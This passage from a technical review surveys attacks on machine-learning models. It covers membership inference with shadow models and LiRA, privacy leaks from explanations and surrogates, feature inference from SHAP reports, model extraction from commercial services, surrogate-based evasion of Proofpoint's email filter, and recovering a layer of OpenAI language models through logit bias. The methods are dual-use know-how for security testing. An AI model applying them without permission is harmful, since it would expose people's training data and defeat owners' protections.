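Some attackers are more interested in the target's training records than in its decisions. Using membership inference, someone might learn that a neighbour's record was in a lender's data on bankrupt customers. Hall and colleagues advised owners to try this attack, among others, on their own systems.

### Shadow models

Models often give more confident answers on their training records than on new ones. To use this, an attacker has to know how large the difference is, but can't measure it on the target without knowing which records the owner trained it on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, got around this with a five-step attack that uses shadow models, which are stand-ins whose training data the attacker chooses.

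1. Collect records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models, each on some of these records, with the same algorithm or commercial service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen. Label the outputs "in" and "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Query the target with the neighbour's record and give its output to the attack model.

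Unlike a surrogate, a shadow model is usually trained without the target's answers, because the attacker wants to imitate how the owner trained the target. The attack works if the target's confidence differs between members and non-members in the same way as the shadow models' does.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attack could identify the training records of models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services, without knowing what kind of model either service produced. The models sorted shoppers into 100 styles based on their purchases. Half the tested records were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the typical shopping style, the attack's precision (the share of records it labeled as members that really were) was 94% on the Google model and 74% on the Amazon model with default settings. The attack also found nearly all the members.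 On a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted.

The attacker doesn't need real records. Shokri and colleagues also generated artificial shopping records by starting from random purchases and changing them until the target model classified them confidently. With shadow models trained on these records, the attack was 90% accurate against Google's model. Generating the records takes many queries, whereas an attacker who already has similar data needs only one query for each person of interest.

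Later work reduced what the attack required. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model and dropped the requirement to know the target's structure. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) classified a record as a member if the target's loss on it was below a threshold, and came close to the accuracy of Shokri's attack.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold doesn't account for some records being easier to predict than others. A model may be confident about an ordinary applicant whether or not their record was in the training data, but high confidence about a very unusual applicant suggests that it was.

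Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record against its own history. Their attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. It takes each model's confidence $q$ in the record's correct answer and converts it to

$$\phi=\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker estimates the mean and variance of $\phi$ for the models that had the record and for those that didn't, then computes

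$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve at the target's value. A large $\Lambda$ is evidence of membership.

Suppose the target is 95% confident about an unusual applicant, so $\phi$ is 2.94. Across shadow models, $\phi$ averages 3 when this applicant is in the training data and 1 when they are not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Then $\Lambda$ is about 6.6, so the target's answer is 6.6 times as likely if the applicant was in its training data as if they were not. For an ordinary applicant, the two averages might be 3.2 and 3.0. The same 95% confidence then gives a ratio of 0.97, which is almost no evidence.

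LiRA needs a lot of computation but few queries. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, each of which took about six minutes to train. They also tested a version in which no shadow model is trained on the record being investigated, so the attacker can prepare the models before choosing whom to investigate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most a fifth fewer members of the training set.

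### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack correctly identifies 50 members and wrongly labels 10 non-members as members, so five out of six of its positive predictions are correct. But it also misses 950 members, so its overall accuracy is only 52%.

A second attack correctly identifies 600 members but also flags 400 non-members. Its accuracy of 60% looks better, but two in five of the people it flags are not members. An adversary who wants to expose a few people with confidence would prefer the first attack.

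A simple attack guesses that an image was in the training data (a "member") if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, this attack had an accuracy of about 60%. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most reliable, and found that only 48% were members. The attack's accuracy came from recognising non-members. They therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Their comparison includes an attack by Long and colleagues that judges only the records most unlike the others.

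| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long's attack on unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Long's attack has the lowest accuracy in the table, yet finds about seven times as many members as Shokri's at this error rate. Shokri's original results also came from models that were easier to attack. Their CIFAR-10 model classified only 60% of new images correctly, compared with 92% for the target in the table. The lower figure suggests that their model had overfitted, or partly memorised its training data.

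Another common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages over error rates that no careful attacker would accept.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high if members are rare. If the 1,000 members are among 99,000 other people, the first attack still finds 50 of them but now wrongly flags 990 people as members, so fewer than one in 20 of the people it flags are members.

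The owner knows which records were in the training data, so a white-hat tester can set the attack's threshold to give exactly 1% false positives on the target. A real attacker has to set it using shadow models and can't check the result, so the tester's results are probably slightly better than a real attacker's would be. For routine monitoring, the owner may not need to run an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data, which any owner can compute quickly.

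### What explanations add

Explanations make a model easier to copy, and they can also reveal which records were in its training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive study of this second risk. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it found that the variance of a gradient explanation across features could help distinguish training records from others, and that the leakage depended on overfitting and the number of features.

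Counterfactuals can give more direct evidence of whether someone was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so a declined applicant who was in the training data should need a larger change to get approved. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) built an attack that uses the distance between a person's record and their counterfactual. It needs one counterfactual per person, but not the model's confidence or the person's true outcome. A stronger version uses shadow models to estimate the distances expected for people who weren't in the training data.

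The experiments tested the stronger version of the attack on home-equity loans, the Adult income data and hospital records of diabetic patients, using three methods of finding counterfactuals. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, followed by the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Source of the counterfactual | Home-equity loans | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.583, 1.35% | 0.499, 1.58% | 0.505, 1.13% |
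| Random search | 0.503, 3.72% | 0.510, 0.95% | 0.505, 1.59% |
| Generative model | 0.679, 5.13% | 0.507, 1.34% | none found |

On Adult and Diabetes, the attack did little better than guessing. Its best result was an AUC of 0.679 on the home-equity loans. In that dataset, members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were, the opposite of what the attack assumed, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the test. Without the reversal, the AUC would have been about 0.32, worse than chance. Their explanation is that a generative model tends to produce records that resemble its training data, so its counterfactuals land near members. That is plausible, but an attacker would need to work out beforehand whether members are closer or farther, perhaps from shadow models.

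In tests on synthetic data, the attack got stronger as the number of features grew into the thousands. A lender whose model uses 20 features is probably less vulnerable to it than a hospital whose model uses thousands of measurements per patient.

Differential privacy can put a ceiling on such attacks. If a service generates counterfactuals with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, changing one training record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The likelihood ratio can't exceed that factor either, so

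$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

When a model is trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can find at most 2.7% of members from one counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training lowers accuracy and may also move the decision boundary, leaving customers with advice that is harder to follow.

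Defences that protect only the prediction can fail when the service also returns explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe an image attack by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared defences for language models). The attack blurs or alters the regions that an explanation marks as important and measures how quickly the target's confidence falls. It still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the confidence scores. Explanations account for only part of the attack's strength, since a version that chose regions without them also did much better than older attacks.

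### Sharing a surrogate

After a white-hat exercise, a model's owner may want to share the surrogate with an auditor, a supplier or the public. Sharing it can expose the people in the training data even if the target stays private.

*Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* (Naretto and Giannotti, 2022) reported that surrogate trees increased exposure to membership inference. A larger study, *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025), fitted Trepan trees to random forests and neural networks, then ran three membership attacks on both the original models and the trees. In one test on the Adult data, the attacker knew nothing about the training records and built shadow models from random inputs. Shokri's attack found 36% of the members by querying a random forest and 77% by querying its tree,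 with similar precision (77% and 79%).

How bad this is depends on how many of the tested records were members. If half were, the attack on the tree is much better. If nearly 80% were, an attacker could match both precision figures by picking records at random, and the higher recall would only mean that the attack picked more of them. Precision stayed near 80% in most of the Adult tests, whichever model was attacked, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The study doesn't report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, which would have helped to show which possibility is correct.

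Small surrogates fitted around individual records mostly leaked no more than the original model did. Naretto and colleagues had to combine many of these surrogates to attack them, and the attack stopped improving at about 80 explained records.

The Trepan trees had an unusual advantage over an outsider's surrogate because Naretto and colleagues had fitted them to the target's own training records, with some artificial ones added. A white-hat tester who follows Hall's advice to train on the owner's inputs does much the same thing. Such a tree can have a leaf that contains a single customer, with thresholds that fit closely around that person's income and debts. A surrogate trained on public or made-up applicants isn't fitted to the customers' records, so it can reveal them only through the target's answers.

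This gives the tester a reason to build two surrogates, one trained on customer records that can stay inside the company and one trained on other inputs that is safer to share. If the auditor needs the first, the tester should run a membership attack on it and merge any leaves that hold only a few people's records before handing it over. Query limits can't protect the surrogate after release, because the recipient can query their copy of the tree as often as they like.

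### Recovering another customer's input

An explanation can also expose someone who was never in the training data. Suppose a lender sends a declined applicant a report that lists the SHAP attribution of each feature but leaves out the feature values. The applicant posts it online, or the lender passes it to a contractor who checks the model for bias. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) showed how a stranger could infer the applicant's private feature values from such a report.

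The attacker first submits applications of their own. Suppose debts of 6,000 get an attribution of −0.05 and debts of 12,000 get −0.20. If another applicant's report shows −0.10 for debts, and the relationship is roughly linear, that applicant owes about 8,000. The calculation is exact for a linear model, because each attribution depends only on its own feature. In other models, the attribution also depends on the applicant's other features, so the result is only an estimate.

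Luo and colleagues tested two attackers, each with about 100 queries, that tried to infer applicants' features from the attributions returned by explanation services from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. The first had a data set similar to the applicants' and used it to train a model that predicted features from attributions. Its estimates were off by 10% on average. The second had no background data, so it sent random inputs and kept those with attributions similar to the applicant's. It recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. Both did best on features that mattered to the model's decision. A feature with no influence gets an attribution near zero whatever its value, so an attacker can't infer the value from it.

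Leaving out a sensitive feature doesn't always protect it. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments by Duddu and Boutet in which attackers inferred race or sex from explanations even though the model had received neither. This was possible because other features were correlated with race and sex.

Differentially private training, a defense against membership inference, protects the people in the training data but not an applicant whose record arrives later. The owner therefore has to treat the applicant's explanation report as personal data, limit who can read it, and delete it when nobody needs it. A white-hat tester can test the risk by hiding the inputs of some old reports and trying to recover them with 100 queries.

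### Language models

It is hard to test fairly whether a language model trained on a particular book, medical note or exam question. Researchers have often treated documents from before a model's training cutoff as members of the training data and later ones as non-members, but old and new documents also differ in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which classifiers that never queried the model beat the published attacks on several such tests.

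Poor results are also hard to interpret, because many researchers used weak attacks to avoid training shadow models, which takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained shadow models and ran LiRA on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

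Banaei and colleagues went further by controlling the training. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to add to the training data. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order but without the added documents. Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model had seen neither document before and saw the chosen one once.

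Training on a document once raised the probability that the model gave to each of the document's tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the document's partner. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. How much of this effect a tester could detect depended on whether they had another model to compare with.

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
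|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.566 | |
| Public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Retrained with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs that a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a set of documents. An outsider could not get the comparison model in the bottom row, but the retrained comparison model works nearly as well.

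The first row shows that a test can find little because it is weak, even when the model holds a trace of the training data. Attacks without a comparison model mostly missed that trace because they ranked documents mainly by how predictable the text was.

Better tests still couldn't identify most individual documents. Even with the ideal comparison model, the main test found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents the test flagged would be non-members. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Detection also varied by source. With a separate threshold for each source, the main test found 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers.

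So the low figures partly reflect real safety, at least for a long document that a small model saw once. They don't carry over to text the model saw repeatedly. When the model had seen the text eight times, the test identified 79% of arXiv papers at a 1% false positive rate, though this figure is rough because it comes from about 100 pairs. A company that trains a model on its own customer records for many passes may be closer to this case. The experiments also don't cover models with far more than 1 billion parameters, and the attacks need the probability of each token, which some commercial services don't return.

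Pooling documents makes detection much easier but introduces another error. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out of the training data still became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had seen other arXiv papers. This increase was larger than the effect of including a paper. An author who compared their papers with unrelated text could therefore conclude that the model had trained on them when it had trained only on similar ones, and adding more papers wouldn't correct the mistake.

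An owner can avoid this problem by planning the test before training. The lender could pair up similar customers, flip a coin to decide which of each pair to leave out of the training data, and record the results. Whether the model trained on them is then the only systematic difference that a later attack could use to tell the two groups apart.

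## Tests by outsiders on live products and services

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers built the target themselves, so they could check any conclusion about it. An outsider who tests a real product has much less control over the target.

The product may alter an input before the model receives it. Pearce and Severi, in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for security testers, warn that saving an adversarial image as a JPEG can ruin it, because the compression changes the pixels that the attacker adjusted. Queries take time and may cost money, and the provider can block the account. The provider can also update the model without notice halfway through a test, which leaves the surrogate training on answers from two versions of the model. A tester can check for this by resending a fixed set of inputs from time to time. If an update changes 2% of the answers,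 resending 50 inputs has about a 64% chance of revealing it, and resending 150 has about a 95% chance.

Outsiders also usually have no ground truth. They can show that an attack works by running it on the product, but they often need the owner to confirm a claim about how the product works inside.

### BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues ran some of their extraction attacks over the internet in 2016. On BigML, they put their own German credit decision tree up for sale from one account and copied it from another. The attack took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for BigML's responses. For anyone who needed more than 1,150 predictions, copying the model would have cost less than paying for each prediction.

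Amazon's service was a harder target because it transformed the inputs before applying its model. The model was a logistic regression, whose weights an attacker can calculate by solving equations. By default, though, the service sorted each numerical feature into bins that held equal shares of the training records, and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the bins by varying one feature at a time and looking for jumps in the probability. For example, if a lender's model returned the same probability for every income from 24,000 to 30,999 and a different one at 31,000, a new bin would start at 31,000. Amazon also accepted incomplete records and set the missing features to zero, so the attacker could send one feature and get an equation with one unknown.

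The whole attack on a model trained on the Adult income data took 1,485 queries, two and a half minutes and $0.15. The attack on a model that recognised digits, with the binning turned off, took 650 queries and $0.07. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested.

The binning did not protect the model, and it also leaked information about the training data. Each bin holds an equal share of the records, so the bin boundaries are percentiles. With ten bins, a tenth of the people in the owner's data have incomes below the lowest income boundary.

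The researchers had information that a stranger using a lender's website might not get. BigML published the number, type and range of the model's features, and the researchers learned the type of model from the services or their documentation. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, so they tested live services but no model that was in use as a product.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

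In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wanted to fool a remote model without necessarily copying it well. They used only the class label it returned for each input. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, which trained neural networks for its customers. After 36 hours they had access to a network with 95% accuracy, but they didn't know its design or how MetaMind had trained it.

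Their attacker started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad. Images of random noise had proved useless as queries, so the attacker let the surrogate choose the next ones:

1. Ask the target to label the images, and train a surrogate on the answers.
2. Use the surrogate's gradient to find how to change each image so that the surrogate's output changes fastest, and move the image a small step that way.
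3. Add the new images to the old ones and start again.

Each round doubled the number of images, which reached 6,400 after six rounds. The finished surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly. Yet when Papernot and colleagues used it to alter 10,000 test images, MetaMind's network misclassified 78.7% of them. When they started from 150 images in the standard test set instead, the surrogate was 81% accurate and the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, so a much more accurate surrogate made the attack only slightly more successful. The changes to the images were large, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, though a person could still read the digits.

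The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows the share of altered images each target misclassified.

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| 800 | Neural network | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| 2,000, chosen more carefully | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 97.7% |
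| 2,000, chosen more carefully | Neural network | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.8% | 97.2% |

These rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, because both targets got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong.

After 800 queries, Google's model looked somewhat more robust than Amazon's. But in two of the other rows Google's was easier to fool, so the ranking depended on the surrogate and the number of queries. A comparison that used only one surrogate could easily get the order wrong. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same 88.9% and suggests, as an explanation, that Google probably used shallow training methods, but adds that there was "no means to verify this".

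### Four commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested vendor-built models in the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained surrogate models on about 5,000 public photographs of ten kinds of object, without using the services' answers. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to 200 photographs each, producing 36,000 altered images. They then repeated the test with photographs of faces on the three services that guess a person's gender.

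Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" with 92% confidence, "sphere" with 87% and "baseball" with 79%. For a handwritten zero, it returned "text", "number" and "symbol", so Papernot's test would make no sense on this service. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each object on each service and set a minimum confidence. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned no acceptable label at or above that minimum.

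On average, Google's service got 23% of the altered objects wrong, Baidu's 19%, Amazon's 7% and Alibaba's 6%. These error rates are far below Papernot's, for several possible reasons. Papernot's surrogates were trained on the target's own answers, and the targets were trained on a standard set of small digit images. Mao's averages also include weak attacks. Mao's regression implies that FGSM, which takes a single step along the surrogate's gradient, would raise the error to about 30% on Google and 14% on Amazon.

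Some of the errors may not come from the attacks. One method, CW2, looks for the smallest change that fools the stand-in, and Mao and colleagues call its transfer trivial. Yet the same regression implies that Google's service got about 18% of CW2's images wrong, compared with 2% for Amazon's. The lists of acceptable labels may have been too strict for Google, though the services' similar reported accuracy on unaltered photographs counts against this. Subtracting each service's errors on the 200 original photographs would show how much the attacks added.

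Mao and colleagues compared their results with earlier conclusions from the laboratory:

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Simpler stand-ins produce better attacks | Failed. In one family of networks, a medium depth worked best |
| Attacks planned on the VGG family of networks transfer widely, and others rarely do | Failed. No family was best throughout |
| Attacks transfer better when the stand-in's raw score for the wrong answer is further ahead | Failed on Amazon and Alibaba. A lead measured in probabilities was a better guide |
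| Attacks almost never make the target give a chosen wrong answer | Partly failed. The stand-in's wrong answer appeared in 3% to 10% of responses |
| Allowing a larger change to any one pixel helps a lot | Partly held. The total size of the change mattered much more |
| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step attacks | Held |

The contradiction in the first row is weaker than it looks because the two studies measured a surrogate's complexity differently. Demontis and colleagues, who reached the original conclusion, measured how much the surrogate's loss varied between training samples, while Mao and colleagues counted its layers. A deep network could be simple by the first measure.

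Another experiment casts doubt on how much the stand-ins contributed. Mao and colleagues added or subtracted 0.1 at random throughout each image, and tried up to 1,000 random patterns until one fooled the stand-in. These images fooled Google's service 39% of the time, Baidu's 37%, Alibaba's 25% and Amazon's 17%. The method beat the average attack on every service, although it used no gradients. The researchers used the stand-in only to pick the pattern, and they did not test patterns picked without it, so even that may not have helped. A white-hat tester should include random changes of the same size as a control, just as the lender's tester changed applicants' address histories.

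The choice of service accounted for 64% of the variation in success rates, and the choice of attack for another 24%. Whether the surrogate model was pretrained, and on what kind of data, accounted for about 1%. For attacks like these, a tester with limited time would do better to try several attack methods than to perfect one surrogate model.

### An email filter that published its scores

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. In 2019 the software wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, of Silent Break Security, used those scores to copy the scoring model. They presented the work on 7 September 2019 in a DerbyCon conference talk, *42* (2019), and released the code, which *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes.

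PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of MITRE's case record, describes the attack step by step. The researchers collected emails with several filter scores in each header, and used correlations to choose the score that best summarised the filter's rating of a message. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email, searched this surrogate offline for the words with the most influence, and then wrote messages that got better scores from the real filter.

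Here outsiders carried out nearly the full exercise. But the case record includes no fidelity figure or control, so we can't tell how closely the copy matched the original or how much of the improvement came from the words chosen using it.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the finding in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the finding's importance and rates its severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The company says the spam score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also says that its spam rules were updated every five minutes, and that most customers had a second engine that adapted to each recipient.

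Both sides could be right, because a message can get a better score from one component and still be stopped by the others. According to the case record, the researchers bypassed the system, but neither account gives the number of messages they sent or the share that arrived. A tester could measure the danger by sending altered and unaltered messages to a mailbox behind the whole product and counting how many of each got through. Repeating the test a week later would show whether the five-minute updates had made the copy useless. The copy might still work if the same features kept their influence from one update to the next.

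Proofpoint's case shows why a model's owner should look for every place where its output leaves the company. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, another mail server might return the message with Proofpoint's scores attached. In effect, outsiders could get the model's predictions in a way that no limit on an official interface would have covered. Proofpoint recommended checking that recipients exist before passing messages on, and said that customers could also remove the header containing the scores without affecting the filtering. Pearce and Severi later advised testers to look for scores in the headers of other email products.

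### One layer of OpenAI's language models

Surrogates of large language models imitate what the models write, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the actual parameters.

At its last step, a language model turns $h$ internal numbers into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. If $g(p)$ stands for the internal numbers for a prompt $p$, the scores are

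$$z = W\,g(p),$$

where the matrix $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The number $h$ is the model's width, which often goes with its total size and which companies tend to keep secret. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the lists of scores can't vary freely. If $h$ were 2, every list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists, however large the vocabulary. The attacker therefore sends random prompts until new lists are just combinations of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point is $h$. The same lists also give $W$ itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

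OpenAI's service didn't return full lists of scores. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushed it into the top five beside the usual favourite, $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B.$$

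Suppose $B$ is 20, and the service returns −0.1 for token $i$ and −2.4 for $R$. Then token $i$'s original score was 17.7 below $R$'s. Repeating this for four tokens at a time gives the whole list.

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
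| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attacks cost little money but required many queries. Recovering ada's layer took up to 20 million, so a limit on queries could have slowed the attack.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and that the two recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones, after accounting for the mixing. The confirmation matters because the method can be wrong. GPT-2 Small, an open model, has a width of 768, but the attack returned 757 because 11 of the dimensions have almost no effect on its output. An owner could also mislead the attacker. Carlini and colleagues made the same model appear to be 1,024 wide by adding small random numbers to the last step.

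The attack recovered one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next, and no immediate practical use for the one they had. A recovered layer and a surrogate can't replace each other, because the layer gives exact information about a small part of the target, while the surrogate approximates the whole.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. One remedy the paper suggests is to stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities completely would not stop it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until one token just overtakes another and work out the scores from that, though this takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Another team discovered the same weakness at about the same time,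 so secrecy would probably not have protected the services for long.

### What interfaces reveal in 2026

Some leading services now return less information than OpenAI's did in early 2024. Chlenski and colleagues found that the services for the GPT-5 and Claude families provide no log-probabilities. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS recommends similar restrictions against people who train stand-in models, such as returning fewer results, rounding numbers to fewer decimal places and limiting queries.

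These measures work better against exact recovery than against imitation. The attack on OpenAI's last layer depended on precise scores, but training a smaller chatbot to imitate a larger one requires only the text of the larger one's responses.

ATLAS also notes that less detailed outputs make it harder for an attacker to verify that an attack works. They make it harder for an honest auditor too. An owner who wants outside scrutiny could limit the detail in public outputs and give approved testers more detailed ones.

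### Permission and the law

Tramèr's and Papernot's teams attacked only models in their own accounts and reported their findings to the companies. Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission first, deleted the data afterwards, and did not recover the layers of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep the weights secure. They chose their five targets because those were the only production models they could get permission to attack in advance.

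Testing without permission is riskier. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid reverse engineering and using outputs to train competing models, so building a surrogate may breach a contract even where it is not a crime. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against computer hacking. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing the tester or closing their account. Because it is about research into security flaws, it may not cover a study of whether a model is biased.

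Some companies offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow certain rules. An offer written for ordinary software bugs may not cover copying a model. An outsider planning this exercise in 2026 should get written permission that covers model extraction, the query budget, and what will happen to the surrogate afterwards.

### Reading COMPAS from outside

ProPublica's reporters could not send queries to COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, so they worked from the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and their age, sex, race and criminal record. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), ProPublica's 2016 analysis fitted a logistic regression to the scores, which amounts to a simple surrogate. Being African-American was associated with a higher score even after the regression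 controlled for age, sex and criminal history, and ProPublica took this as evidence of racial bias.

Rudin and colleagues replicated the result but rejected the conclusion. The regression assumed that each extra year of age has the same effect, and they argue that COMPAS doesn't work that way. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a score depends only on age. It is 9 at age 20, 6 at age 30 and 3 at age 60, so it falls quickly at first and then slowly. Group A has one person aged 20 and one aged 30, and group B has one aged 30 and one aged 60. A tester who doesn't know the formula fits a surrogate with a straight line for age and a constant for each group:

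| Group | Age | Real score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 8.1 |
| A | 30 | 6 | 6.9 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 6.3 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 2.7 |

The surrogate explains 90% of the variance in the scores. It also adds 0.6 points for belonging to group A, although the real score doesn't use group membership and is 6 for both 30-year-olds. A straight line can't fit the steep fall in scores among the young, and group A is younger, so the surrogate uses group membership to make up part of the difference. In Broward County, African-American defendants were also younger on average than white defendants.

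Assuming a straight line was reasonable, because the documentation from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, described the score that way. Rudin and colleagues tested that description using the raw scores. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate parts, and that every part except those for age can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should then show the effect of age alone, because no other part has raised it. These lowest scores did not lie on a straight line. They fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

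They then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. For the general score, their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are known. Including race reduced the error only slightly, by about 1.5% to 3%, but it did so in all eight comparisons they report.

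Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS could also be wrong. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 items, and they had none of the answers about work and education. If hardly any 19-year-olds give the lowest-risk answers to those questions, even the lowest score at 19 would include some points for work and education, and the effect of age would look steeper than it is. Rudin and colleagues think it likely that the data include people with the lowest-risk answers at most ages, but they couldn't check this for the missing items. They say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their account.

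They make the same criticism of other attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's data. If a questionnaire answer missing from the data is correlated with age, a surrogate will attribute that answer's effect to age. This is also a problem for the COMPAS surrogates that Tan and colleagues trained, since their test found signs of missing features.

ProPublica also compared the scores with what the defendants later did, and found different error rates for black and white defendants. That comparison needs no surrogate, so a mistake about age can't invalidate it in the same way. Rudin and colleagues criticise it because it doesn't allow for age or criminal history, and because a model based on age alone would look just as unfair by the same measure. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims using a different definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning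 for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) cites three critical replies and says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", but it credits the affair with exposing the problems of secret scores in courts.

Neither the regression nor the reconstruction can therefore establish whether race or something closely related to it affects the score. Northpointe could quickly settle the question about age by scoring one set of answers at every age from 18 to 70, but outsiders have only the log. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who faced the same obstacle after being denied parole. He found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire but couldn't show that it had changed his score.

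## Developers' own tests, real campaigns and surveys of practice

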